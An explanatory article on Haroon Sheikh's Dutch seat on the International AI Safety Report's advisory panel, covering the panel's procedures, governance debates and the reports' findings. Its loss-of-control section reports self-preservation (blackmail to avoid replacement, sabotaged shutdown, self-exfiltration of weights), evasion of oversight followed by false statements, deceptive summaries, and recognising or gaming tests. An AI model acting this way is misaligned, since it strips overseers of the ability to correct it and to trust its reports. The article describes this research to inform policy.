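# Haroon Sheikh on the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report

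## Haroon Sheikh and the Dutch seat on the panel

Haroon Sheikh, a philosopher and political scientist, holds the Dutch seat on the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report. He is a senior research fellow at the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (usually known by its Dutch initials, WRR), an independent body that advises the Dutch government and parliament. He is also professor of Strategic Governance of Global Technologies at VU Amsterdam.

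The International AI Safety Report is a recurring survey of the science on general-purpose AI, meaning AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT, that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers the systems' capabilities, their risks and ways to manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, is the Chair and has ultimate responsibility for the text. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a short update between full editions, lists the other people involved. A writing group of researchers drafts the report. Countries and international organisations nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, which advises the Chair on the content. A Secretariat runs the process, with staff at the UK's AI Security Institute and at Mila, the AI research institute in Montréal that Bengio founded.

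Sheikh's name appears in all three main editions published so far: the interim report of May 2024, the first full edition of 29 January 2025 (the 2025 report), and the second full edition of February 2026 (the 2026 report).

### Where the report came from

In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an international scientific report on the risks of cutting-edge AI (Landi, *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled*, 2024). The UK commissioned Bengio to chair it, according to the government's online notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Every country invited to Bletchley could nominate someone to advise Bengio, which is how the Netherlands got a seat on the panel.

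The report's model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) names the climate panel's reports as the inspiration, and British officials cited the same precedent when they published the drafting principles. Presumably part of the appeal is that governments find it harder to dismiss a report when they chose some of its advisers.

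The report has changed its name more than once, which can make the early documents confusing. At the summit it was the State of the Science Report. On 1 February 2024 Michelle Donelan, then the UK's Technology Secretary, presented the panel alongside Bengio during a visit to Montréal. The UK government's press release of that day, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, used the name International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. By May the title was the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which became the subtitle in January 2025, when the report took its present name. Donelan spoke in the press release of "frontier AI", a term for the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, while the later editions are about general-purpose AI.

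The report had an interim version because of the summit schedule. South Korea was due to host the next summit in the spring of 2024, and France the one after. The British government wanted initial findings for the Korean meeting and a second publication for the French one, which left Bengio about six months from the Bletchley announcement to the first text. *Nuria Oliver joins International Scientific Expert Advisory Panel on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a notice from ELLIS Alicante, the Spanish nominee's research institute, gave the end of 2024 as the target for the second publication. It came out four weeks into 2025, slightly late but still before the French summit.

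### Sheikh's career and the WRR

Sheikh studied public administration, political science and philosophy in Leiden and Oxford. He wrote a doctoral thesis in philosophy on the influence of ancient traditions on modern societies, and the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk was one of his supervisors. The WRR's biography of him also lists work in finance, as a principal researcher on emerging markets for the investment firms Cyrte and Dasym. From 2015 to 2018 he ran the FreedomLab think tank, which worked on new technology and changes in the balance of world power. He joined the WRR in October 2018, according to his VU Amsterdam profile page, *prof. dr. Haroon Sheikh*, and he has written a column for the newspaper NRC Handelsblad since 2016.

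His books and other posts also mostly concern technology and geopolitics. A November 2025 speaker biography from the Digital Society Conference, *Haroon Sheikh*, lists *The Rise of the East*, *Hydropolitics*, *Embedding Technopolis* and *Atlas of the Digital World*. It also mentions his seat on the MSI-AI, an expert committee of the Council of Europe, and his involvement in Project Eurostack, which is about Europe's control over its digital infrastructure. His VU chair is a professorship by special appointment, which in the Netherlands is usually a part-time post funded by an outside body.

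*Opgave AI*, a 2021 WRR report with Sheikh as first author, best explains his place on the panel. It is number 105 in the council's series and was the country's best-known policy study of AI when the Netherlands needed someone for the panel. The report treats AI as a "system technology", the WRR's term for a technology that spreads through the whole of society with effects nobody can predict in advance. *WRR Rapport 105 — Opgave AI*, a guide to the report from the Amsterdam research institute Waag, compares AI in this sense to electricity and the internet, and describes the report as the flagship Dutch policy framing of the subject. The English edition, *Mission AI* (Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers, 2023), appeared in an open-access series that the WRR uses for work relevant beyond Dutch policy. Corien Prins, the second author, chaired the WRR at the time and is a professor of law and information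 technology at Tilburg University.

The WRR has no direct equivalent in many countries. According to ONE Conference's speaker biography, *Haroon Sheikh*, its remit is to inform and advise government and parliament on major questions for society, such as climate policy, sustainable healthcare and the changing world order. It does not make policy or regulate anyone. In *Quality infrastructure in a fragmenting world order*, an interview with the Dutch accreditation council (RvA), Sheikh said, "We provide a framework for thinking. Political choices remain political choices." The government must respond formally to a WRR report, but it adopts only some of the recommendations. Sheikh added that a few gain acceptance only later, once circumstances have changed.

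People at the WRR can criticise the government in public, and Sheikh has done so. The WRR had advised the government to concentrate on mastering AI in particular sectors, such as agriculture and healthcare. In *The West will have to run to keep up* (de Jong, 2023), a May 2023 interview with VU Amsterdam's magazine, Sheikh complained that the government "failed to embrace our recommendations" and that Dutch efforts were still fragmented as a result. He thought other steps, such as better control of digital records, were coming far too slowly. Within a year he was the Dutch nominee. A civil servant in the ministry responsible for digital policy could hardly have spoken that way, and the nomination suggests that the government did not mind sending someone who had.

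This independence has limits. The Dutch government chose Sheikh and could presumably choose someone else for a later edition. As a research fellow at an advisory council, he has no authority to commit the Netherlands to anything, though the panel's role does not require it, since its members comment on the science and endorse no policy. Sheikh also takes part in Eurostack and argues in keynotes that a European approach to digital technology is both feasible and necessary. He therefore has a position on who should build and control AI, though it was not given to him by a ministry or an employer in the industry.

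### The company he keeps

Other countries made quite different choices. About half of the national nominees worked for a ministry or another part of government, according to the job titles in the official membership list, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice (version of 4 July 2025). Guillaume Avrin of France was the national coordinator for AI at the General Directorate of Enterprises, in the economy ministry. Türkiye nominated Ahmet Halit Hatip, a director general at its Ministry of Industry and Technology. The US nominee, Abby Warren, was the deputy general counsel for AI and technology at the Department of Commerce.

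Japan instead nominated someone from industry, Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony. A third group comes from universities and research institutes. Yi Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Balaraman Ravindran teaches at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and Spain's Nuria Oliver, a researcher for more than 25 years, directs ELLIS Alicante.

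Mona Nemer, Canada's Chief Science Advisor, perhaps has the role closest to Sheikh's, because she also brings research to people in power. New Zealand and the United Kingdom also nominated science advisers, Gill Jolly and Chris Johnson. Jolly and Johnson work inside ministries and Nemer holds a government office, whereas Sheikh's employer advises parliament as well as ministers and publishes its views.

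Sheikh, the Dutch nominee, is more unusual on the panel for his distance from the ministries than for not working at an AI laboratory, since nobody on the July 2025 list works for a company that builds the most capable models. Avrin's job was to coordinate French AI policy, so he was advising on a survey that other people might use to judge that policy. Sheikh has no such programme to defend, but he has less to offer than Zeng or Ravindran on questions about how a model works or what an experiment measured. His training fits the parts of the subject that deal with institutions, economies and relations between states.

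How the Dutch government chose Sheikh is unclear. The British notices explain which countries and organisations may nominate, but no Dutch government or WRR document explaining the choice appears to be public. *Opgave AI* is the obvious explanation, but this is a guess.

### The record of his membership

The starting date is the least certain part. VU Amsterdam lists Sheikh as an adviser to the report from 1 January 2024, but two of his other posts on the same page begin on that day, so the date may only mean "early 2024". The press release of 1 February 2024 gave the panel 32 members and named three of them, Kitano, the UN technology envoy Amandeep Gill and the UK's chief scientific adviser Angela McLean, with the rest in a separate list. Thirty nations, the EU and the UN account for all 32 places, so the Netherlands must have had a nominee by then, and it was very probably Sheikh.

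The record is clear from May 2024, when the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), listed "Dr. Haroon Sheikh" of the WRR as the panel member for the Netherlands. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), repeated the entry in its contributor list. By then the OECD had joined the nominating bodies and the panel had 33 seats. The UK government still listed Sheikh in the Dutch seat on 4 July 2025, and the Digital Society Conference introduced him that November as a current member of the report's expert committee.

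The contributor page of the 2026 report refers readers to a website for the names of the panel, but the names also appear in the report's author list. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one person, which makes 32. After the writers and senior advisers, their author list has a run of exactly 32 names in alphabetical order, from Leandro Angelo Aguirre to Liming Zhu, including Haroon Sheikh. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page that the department has since updated, confirms that Zhu was Australia's representative on the panel, so the run is clearly the panel. Bengio and colleagues list the same names in the citation they recommend at the back of the report. Sheikh was therefore still a member for the February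 2026 edition, which is the latest dated record of his membership.

Several other seats changed hands over those two years. Bronwyn Fox first held the Australian seat, which was vacant in July 2025 and then went to Zhu. Johnson had replaced McLean in the British seat by January 2025. The American seat passed from Saif Khan, an adviser at the Department of Commerce, to Warren, who is not on the 2026 author list. Sheikh kept the Dutch seat, and at least ten other members of the interim report's panel, including Nemer, Zeng and Ravindran, also stayed through to 2026. These members have advised on every edition.

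## How the panel advises the Chair

Sheikh and the other panel members work under rules that the British government published on 1 February 2024, the day it presented the panel, in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety: Principles and Procedures*. Members comment on drafts, and Bengio, as Chair, decides what to do with the comments. A member who still disagrees can have a note of disagreement in the published report, but cannot block publication or change the wording without Bengio's agreement.

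### From nomination to final text

The Secretariat assembles the panel from the countries' nominations. Membership comes up for review after every AI summit, when governments can nominate someone else.

The panel should meet at least twice during the writing of each report. Bengio presides, and the members give feedback on drafts. For the interim report, they began advising before there was a full draft. In his foreword, Bengio thanked them for "initially shaping the report's scope" and for later commenting on the complete text. The early stage may well matter more, because discussing scope can settle whether a topic gets a chapter, while comments on a finished draft mostly affect how the chapter reads.

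The Secretariat then collates the comments and coordinates the edits. It has some influence of its own, because its staff advise Bengio on which writers to appoint and how to make the text suitable for policymakers. The rules don't require anyone to publish the comments.

If members disagree, Bengio and the Secretariat try to bring them to consensus. If that fails, Bengio decides. The members then receive a near-final version, and anyone who still objects may have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

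Bengio alone has the final say on the report's scope, writers, content and wording, but he must follow its principles. They require the report to cite only high-quality sources, acknowledge the limits of the evidence, explain where and why experts disagree, stay neutral on policy and make no policy recommendations. The ban on policy recommendations probably makes the panel possible, since China and the United States can each send someone to comment on the evidence without endorsing the other's laws.

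The UK government has described the panel's influence in ways that are hard to reconcile with these rules. On a web page about the interim report, it wrote that the panel had "overseen" the work, but the panel only advises. On its page for the 2025 report, it wrote that there was "no industry or government influence over the content", but about half of the national nominees worked for governments, and their job was to influence the content. It presumably meant that no government or company controlled the content.

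### An invented objection

Suppose a draft says "AI systems will probably escape human control within ten years", citing a few laboratory tests and a survey. One panel member thinks this overstates the risk of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. The member tells the Secretariat that the tests used artificial settings and that few people answered the survey.

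The writers may agree with the member and tone the sentence down. Readers see only the new wording, so nobody outside the process will know that the member influenced it.

Another member may think the same sentence too mild. Bengio and the Secretariat would then look for wording that both can accept. The obvious solution is to describe the disagreement, which the principles require anyway. The report would say that some researchers expect loss of control within a decade while others think it decades away or very unlikely, and would give their reasons. The prediction that the first member wanted removed would stay in the report as the opinion of some researchers.

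Bengio may instead find the evidence convincing and keep the sentence. When the near-final version arrives, the member can drop the objection, and the published report will look as if nobody had objected. The member can also ask for a note. This wouldn't remove the sentence, but the Secretariat would print the note with the member's name and country if it followed the practice of the interim report.

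A member might also object for political reasons, for instance because the sentence could encourage regulation the member's government opposes. Bengio could reasonably dismiss this objection, since the principles call for an objective and impartial reading of the evidence. But a capable nominee could usually find a scientific argument for the same change, which Bengio would have to answer on its merits.

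### The dissents in print

The interim report has an appendix called "Differing views" with two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, who was then at Science Foundation Ireland. None of the other 31 members, including the Dutch nominee, recorded a dissent there.

In his first note, Seoighe said he thought the interim report was "excessively negative" and worried that readers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. In his second, he asked for more on how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and on the regulation that might reduce the harm. He also wanted future editions to cover human rights assessments, which check a system's effects on people's rights before anyone builds or deploys it, and called their absence a significant omission.

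Neither note disputes a particular finding, and Seoighe did not oppose the project. Before the interim report came out, he told the Business Post that it would be crucial to avoiding a late rush to regulate (*UK-led AI risk report will avoid 'late scramble' on safety*).

Ireland's objections seem to have had some effect. In Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025), published the day after the 2025 report, Seoighe said that Ireland had objected to how earlier drafts treated human rights and that "the team in the UK" had dealt with this in later versions. He described himself as a conduit for Irish AI researchers, among them Susan Leavy of University College Dublin, who he said had ended up in the core writing group. The 2025 report lists her as a senior adviser, a less central role, but the interim report did not list her at all. A panel nominee can therefore be useful to their country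 by bringing in other people as well as by commenting.

The 2026 report did not keep everything Ireland had secured in an earlier edition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left broader concerns, including human rights, fairness and privacy, to other assessments such as the UN's. Bengio had the authority to decide the scope, and a member who had secured a passage in one edition had no right to have it kept in the next.

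The contents lists of the 2025 and 2026 reports have no "Differing views" section. This is only weak evidence that the members had come to agree, since the rules also allow dissent in footnotes and many objections are never published.

The lack of a Dutch note in the interim report is just as hard to interpret. Sheikh may have agreed with the text, the writers may have accepted his comments, or his reservations may have been too small to publish under his name. His membership also does not commit him to the findings. The disclaimers in the 2024 and 2025 editions state that the report does not represent the views of the Chair or any individual in the writing or advisory groups. The 2026 edition changed this to "does not necessarily represent".

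### "Technical feedback only"

The 2026 report describes the panel's role more narrowly than the earlier editions did. On the contributors' page, Bengio and colleagues write that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. The writing team, led by Bengio, "jointly had full discretion" over the content.

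Most of this was already the case in 2024. The panel was always advisory, and the report was always supposed to be neutral on policy. The writers' discretion is not new, since the interim and 2025 reports both state that the writers collectively had "full discretion". The 2024 rules give Bengio, rather than the writers, the final say, but this makes little practical difference because he appoints and leads them.

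The word "technical" could mark a real change, because in 2024 Bengio credited the panel with helping to shape the scope, which goes beyond technical feedback. The panel may still have helped to narrow the scope of the 2026 report, since the foreword attributes that change to "extensive consultation" without naming the people consulted. Excluding social and economic questions would matter to Sheikh, given his training, but it seems unlikely that the word does so. The 2024 principles count socio-economic evidence as part of the report's subject, and the 2026 edition has chapters on labour markets and human autonomy. The phrase is more likely there to reassure governments that their nominees have not agreed to anything.

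The panel now shares the review with more groups than it used to. For the interim report, Bengio kept private companies out of the review to avoid conflicts of interest, and consulted only a few civil society groups. By 2026 the consolidated draft went to the panel, the senior advisers, some 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers and Bengio considered all the feedback and used it "where appropriate". Formally, the panel differs from the other reviewers because it meets with the Chair and has the right to a note of dissent, but the 2026 description of the review process mentions neither.

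It is unclear whether the right still exists. The detailed procedures of 2024 applied only to the interim and 2025 reports, and called for a review and update before any further report. No updated version appears to be public. The British government's notice about the panel still mentions that the report can note dissenting views, and the only change it records up to July 2025 is a new list of members. Most likely everyone carried on under the old rules, but nobody seems to have confirmed this publicly.

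### Should governments approve the text?

Under this system, governments can comment through their nominees but have no vote. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the model for the report, gives them far more power. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) explains that representatives of 195 member states must approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. Approval requires consensus, so a determined delegation could hold up a sentence like the invented one on loss of control until the wording suited it.

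The case for this is political, since a government that has approved a text will find it awkward to dismiss the findings later. Pouget and colleagues also think the negotiation is itself valuable, because officials who work through the evidence together later meet in other international talks and make policy at home.

The climate panel's process is slow, though. A full cycle typically takes five to seven years, while the 2024 report on AI took about six months. Critics have also accused the climate panel of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. Pouget and colleagues expect political pressure to do the most damage where the evidence is uncertain, for example when authors estimate how likely a future scenario is. Much of the debate about AI risk involves this kind of uncertainty.

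Their paper came out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024. They praised the interim report as the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks, but objected that only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, had taken part, and that the British government had set the procedures "unilaterally" and given the Chair full editorial control. The British government's page for the 2025 report instead describes the procedures as "agreed by the Chair and Expert Advisory Panel". Both accounts could be true, since the rules appeared on the day the panel was presented, so its members probably had little time to draft them but may have agreed to them. Kwan Yee Ng, one of the paper's many co-authors, was also in the interim report's writing group.

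Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad report every few years on the benefits and risks of AI, with governments closely involved in the drafting. Independent scientists would write a separate annual report on the risks of advanced AI. Governments might ignore a scientists' report in which they had no say, so Pouget and colleagues suggested that the UN could draw on the scientists' technical work and lend it political weight, through shared advisers or observer seats, as long as the two reports did not become so closely linked that the annual one slowed down.

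In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a single body meant to provide both benefits. Trager had also been a core contributor to the 2024 paper. A committee of experts without ties to government or industry would write an annual report, and a council of 40 member states would review it. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote, much as a panel member can under Bengio's rules, but changing the text itself would require two thirds of the council to agree.

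With all 40 states voting, an amendment would need 27 votes. One government could no longer hold up a sentence, which is a clear improvement on line-by-line consensus if the report has to come out every year. But 27 governments could still rewrite a scientific finding because they disliked it. The council would also have to approve the finished report by two thirds, so 14 governments that had failed to change a sentence could block the whole report. Morse and colleagues accept some political intervention because they expect governments to publicise and use a report that they have approved.

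The UN chose neither plan, and in August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations among member states, which the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes as "arduous". According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and their findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 from a list that the Secretary-General had drawn up from more than 2,600 applications. In March the experts elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

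Governments have a formal say in who sits on the UN's panel but not in what it writes. For Sheikh's panel, by contrast, each government picks its nominee without needing anyone's approval. Other people write the report, but the nominee can argue over every draft.

Bengio's arrangement seems better for a subject that changes this fast. A government's nominee can object publicly in a footnote without delaying anyone else, and the interim report came out on time with Seoighe's two notes in it. But a government that has only nominated a commentator has little stake in the findings and may not use them.

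### Promoting the report in the Netherlands

The members also have a second task. According to the British government's membership list, the panel "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". The principles and procedures do not mention this duty, and nobody appears to check whether members carry it out. ELLIS Alicante, the Spanish nominee's institute, said in 2024 that the aim was to help policymakers and technologists make informed decisions about AI safety.

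In the Netherlands, the clearest official reference is to Sheikh himself. On 12 December 2025, the Dutch government (2025) sent parliament a letter, signed by two ministers and a state secretary, responding to advice on AI and foreign policy from the Advisory Council on International Affairs. In a passage on the AI summits, the government wrote that Sheikh plays "een prominente rol" (a prominent role) in the expert panel, which it said publishes AI safety reports to increase international understanding of the risks. It did not explain what made his role prominent, and it was wrong to say that the panel publishes the reports, since the panel only advises on them.

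The ten-page letter cites none of the report's findings. The ministers' claim that AI will probably strengthen almost every existing threat to the Netherlands is based on an analysis by the country's intelligence and counter-terrorism services. That is a natural source for a Dutch government, but the choice suggests that the ministers valued having someone on the panel more than using its work.

Other Dutch politicians have also turned to different sources. When a member of parliament asked about the risks of increasingly autonomous AI assistants, State Secretary Aerdts (2026) cited a forecast by TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, in an April 2026 reply. Later that year, *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, a policy paper by the Volt MP Dassen, opened with loss of control, the kind of risk on which the International AI Safety Report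 collects evidence. Dassen cited an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive to avoid replacement, and a study of models that sabotaged their own shutdown. He also complained that parliament gives AI little attention, with only about 25 motions a year, and called for a Dutch council of AI experts to advise on technical and political questions.

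TNO's own work comes closest to the report. Its research web page *Cybersecure AI* describes a study for the Ministry of Economic Affairs on the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers have to decide on incomplete information because AI develops faster than knowledge and regulation. Bengio and colleagues use the same term for this problem, which the 2026 report is intended to help with. TNO's study of AI safety combines scenarios with a survey of AI safety institutes abroad, a market consultation and an overview of Dutch initiatives. It led to a recommendation to explore setting up a Dutch AI Security Institute, a counterpart to the British body that hosts the report's Secretariat.

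The shared term suggests that the report's ideas have reached people who advise the Dutch government, though it does not show how. Sheikh could have passed them on, but TNO works on general-purpose AI risk as part of a wider consortium, and its researchers could easily have read the report themselves. The report had other Dutch connections too. Lucia Velasco of Maastricht University was in the writing group for the 2025 and 2026 reports, so she had a more direct role in writing the text than Sheikh did, and the Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit reviewed the 2026 draft.

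The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources has a web page that introduces the 2026 report, summarises findings, and names the Australian panel member and the Australian organisations that contributed. By contrast, a Dutch official who read only the December 2025 letter would learn that Sheikh was on the panel, but not what the reports had found.

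## What the 2024 and 2025 reports concluded

Sheikh and the other panel members first advised on the interim report of May 2024. It concluded that general-purpose AI was improving quickly and already did some harm, but that experts disagreed about how dangerous it would become. The 2025 report reached much the same conclusion with more evidence. AI has changed a great deal since both reports were published.

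### The interim report

Seventy-five experts, including the panel's members, contributed to the interim report. Bengio limited its scope to general-purpose AI at least as capable as the best systems of the day, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3. He excluded "narrow" AI, which performs one task or a few similar ones, although it can also lead to biased hiring decisions or harmful medical treatment. He also excluded autonomous weapons, which governments discuss elsewhere. The report was not meant to assess the benefits of AI in full, which may partly explain why Seoighe, the Irish nominee, found its tone so negative.

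Most experts agreed in May 2024 that general-purpose AI could hold a fluent conversation, write short computer programs and solve textbook problems in mathematics and science. They also agreed that it could not control a robot to do household tasks, reliably avoid false statements or develop entirely new complex ideas. Progress had been fast. Five years earlier GPT-2, then the most advanced language model, could not always count to ten. The report attributed most of the improvement to "scaling", which means training models with ever more data and computing power. The computing power used to train the leading models had been growing about fourfold a year.

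Experts disagreed about whether this would continue. Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely. They disagreed mainly about whether scaling further and refining existing techniques would fix problems such as unreliability, or whether that would take new research breakthroughs. People who expected rapid progress tended to worry more about the risks, though their views also depended on what they thought society would do to limit those risks.

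The report described some harms as well documented, including scams, fake pornographic images of real people and biased decisions. It found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks, and no clear evidence that it made dangerous pathogens easier to obtain than the internet already did. Many economists expected modest effects on jobs over the next decade, but some expected substantial effects within five to ten years.

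The interim report found that developers understood little about how their own models worked and tested them mainly with spot checks, which often miss hazards. It also found that no technique could guarantee that a model was safe. In the conclusion, Bengio and the writers invoked the precautionary principle and wrote of an "urgent need" to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. This comes close to a policy recommendation, which the report was not supposed to make.

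### Three questions and three kinds of risk

The 2025 report, which had 96 contributors, examined what general-purpose AI can do, what its risks are, and what techniques can reduce them. It found that since the interim report, models had reached expert level in some tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Companies were also investing heavily in AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human oversight.

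The answer to the third question had changed less. Developers could train a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave, so it learned to resist them, but users could still find new ways around the safeguards with low to moderate effort. Some evidence suggested that training on human feedback could backfire, because people sometimes reward a model for errors they fail to spot.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report uses the same three classes of risk as the interim report. Malicious use covers people who use AI to do harm, and malfunctions cover harm that nobody intended. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society, regardless of what any single model does.

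The evidence on cyberattacks, one form of malicious use, changed considerably in a few months. In a test based on a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024 found 21% of the vulnerabilities in a set of software. OpenAI's o1, released that September, found 79%. But finding a flaw in source code is easier than breaking into a live system, where the attacker knows little about the target and one wrong character can ruin an attempt. On another set of hacking challenges, models working without guidance solved none that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. There was therefore strong evidence that AI had improved at finding vulnerabilities, one step of an attack, but much weaker evidence that it could replace a skilled attacker.

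The report's example of a malfunction in the legal profession shows how a test result can mislead people. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% in a simulated bar exam, which persuaded some lawyers to use it in their work. It did substantially worse when compared with people who had passed the exam on their first attempt. Lawyers who used the model without checking its output properly faced professional consequences for its errors, and some legal briefs cited precedents that did not exist. These were known cases, and the report had little evidence on how common such failures were.

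The evidence on systemic risks included a study of an online marketplace for freelance work. It found that, four months after its release, ChatGPT had caused a 2% drop in the number of writing jobs posted there and a 5.2% drop in writers' monthly earnings. Freelance writers are probably among the easiest workers to replace with a chatbot, so this was weak evidence about employment in general. The 2026 report cites broader studies, with mixed results. Research from the United States and Denmark found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and its overall employment. Several other studies found that employment had fallen since late 2022 among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations, but not among their older colleagues.

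### The evidence dilemma

Because the evidence is so patchy, governments face what the 2025 report calls the "evidence dilemma", the problem TNO has studied for the Dutch government. If they act early, their measures may be ineffective or unnecessary. The 2026 report adds that poor measures can become entrenched, presumably because laws and agencies are hard to undo. If governments wait for better evidence, a risk may arrive before they are ready.

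As an example of how quickly this can happen, Bengio and the writers noted that academic cheating with general-purpose AI went from negligible to widespread within a year. Schools and universities can adapt to cheating after the fact, but a government that waited for proof that AI could help someone start a pandemic might not get it until a pandemic had started. AI companies make the dilemma worse by telling governments and outside researchers much less than they know about their models.

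One partial solution is to decide in advance what evidence will trigger which measures. For example, a company might promise to add safeguards if a model scores high enough on a test of knowledge about biological weapons. Another is to require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it, so that a lack of evidence delays the release instead of the safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they would manage risks as their models improved, though most such commitments were still voluntary. Several developers also added safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Acting without proof seems sensible in this case, given how much harm a mistake could do.

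These approaches depend on tests that reliably detect dangerous abilities. By the 2026 report, models could more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release, and the promised safeguards would never take effect.

### Loss of control in three editions

The evidence dilemma is perhaps most severe for loss of control, since losing control could be catastrophic and has never happened on the scale that worries researchers. The three editions define loss of control slightly differently, and their wording about current systems became less reassuring.

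| Edition | What loss of control means | Assessment of current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, 2024 | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even if they are clearly causing harm | "no significant loss of control risk" |
| 2025 report | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | Not capable of undermining human control, but with "rudimentary" versions of some relevant abilities |
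| 2026 report | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | Some "early signs of relevant capabilities", but too weak for loss of control to happen |

In all three editions, some experts considered loss of control implausible. In 2024 and 2025, others thought it likely, and a middle group thought it worth attention because it would be so severe. The interim report described this middle group as seeing a "low-likelihood" risk, which the 2025 report changed to "modest-likelihood". The 2026 report merged the last two groups into one that thought the risk likely enough to merit attention. This may reflect a shift in opinion, but the reports gave no figures for the size of each group, so it could also just be editing.

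The evidence did change between the two reports. In 2024 much of it was mathematical. In models of idealised agents, many goals are easier to achieve if nobody can interfere, so a sufficiently capable agent would tend to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The 2024 report pointed out a weakness in this work. Most of it assumes an agent with a randomly chosen goal, but developers have considerable influence over what their systems pursue. There was little experimental evidence, and it included chatbots that changed their stated opinions to match the user's.

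The 2025 report treats whether AI could undermine human control and whether it would as separate questions. On the first, an outside evaluation commissioned by OpenAI found that o1 had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", meaning the pursuit of goals by evading human oversight. On the second, Bengio and the writers drew on research into how training goes wrong. In one study, people gave an AI system feedback on its summaries without enough time to check them. This feedback unintentionally rewarded deception, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less true, some with invented quotations.

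By 2026 researchers had seen more worrying behaviour in laboratory tests. Some models, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that a task might be a test. Bengio and colleagues also gave more attention to where people deploy AI, since an agent with access to cloud computing can do damage that a customer service chatbot can't.

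These experiments are better evidence than the mathematics because they involve real models. But an instruction to succeed at all costs encourages misbehaviour, so the results show more about what models can do than about what they would do in ordinary use. The signs that models can recognise a test are arguably more serious, because they also cast doubt on the reassuring results. At the time, the main reassurance was that models were not competent enough to get far. They could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and they lost track during long tasks.

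### A narrower report in 2026

Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" and so dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which all had chapters in 2025. The 2026 edition also no longer has chapters on market concentration or on the gap between the few countries that develop advanced AI and the rest. A new chapter covers human autonomy, including early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking.

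This reversed some of Bengio's earlier plans. In a note at the end of the interim report, he had named the global AI divide and the environment as topics that the next edition should cover in more detail, but both lost their chapters one edition later.

Bengio and colleagues explained that the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is most limited. Leaving the broader effects to others is a reasonable division of labour, but it means that the 2026 report omits some of the best-documented harms. The 2025 report lists biased outputs and privacy violations among the well-established harms, and bias remained a problem after it was published. A policymaker who wants the series' assessment of bias has to go back to the 2025 report, which describes, for example, how language models respond differently to African American English than to standard American English.

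### What has overtaken the reports

The 2025 report was already out of date when it appeared, since it covered research published before 5 December 2024 and OpenAI shared early results from o3 in the weeks before publication. Bengio added a note saying that the model had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he had thought out of reach until recently. He asked readers to keep in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the writers assessed the risks.

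The 2026 report became outdated even faster. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported time horizons of up to 27 hours in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

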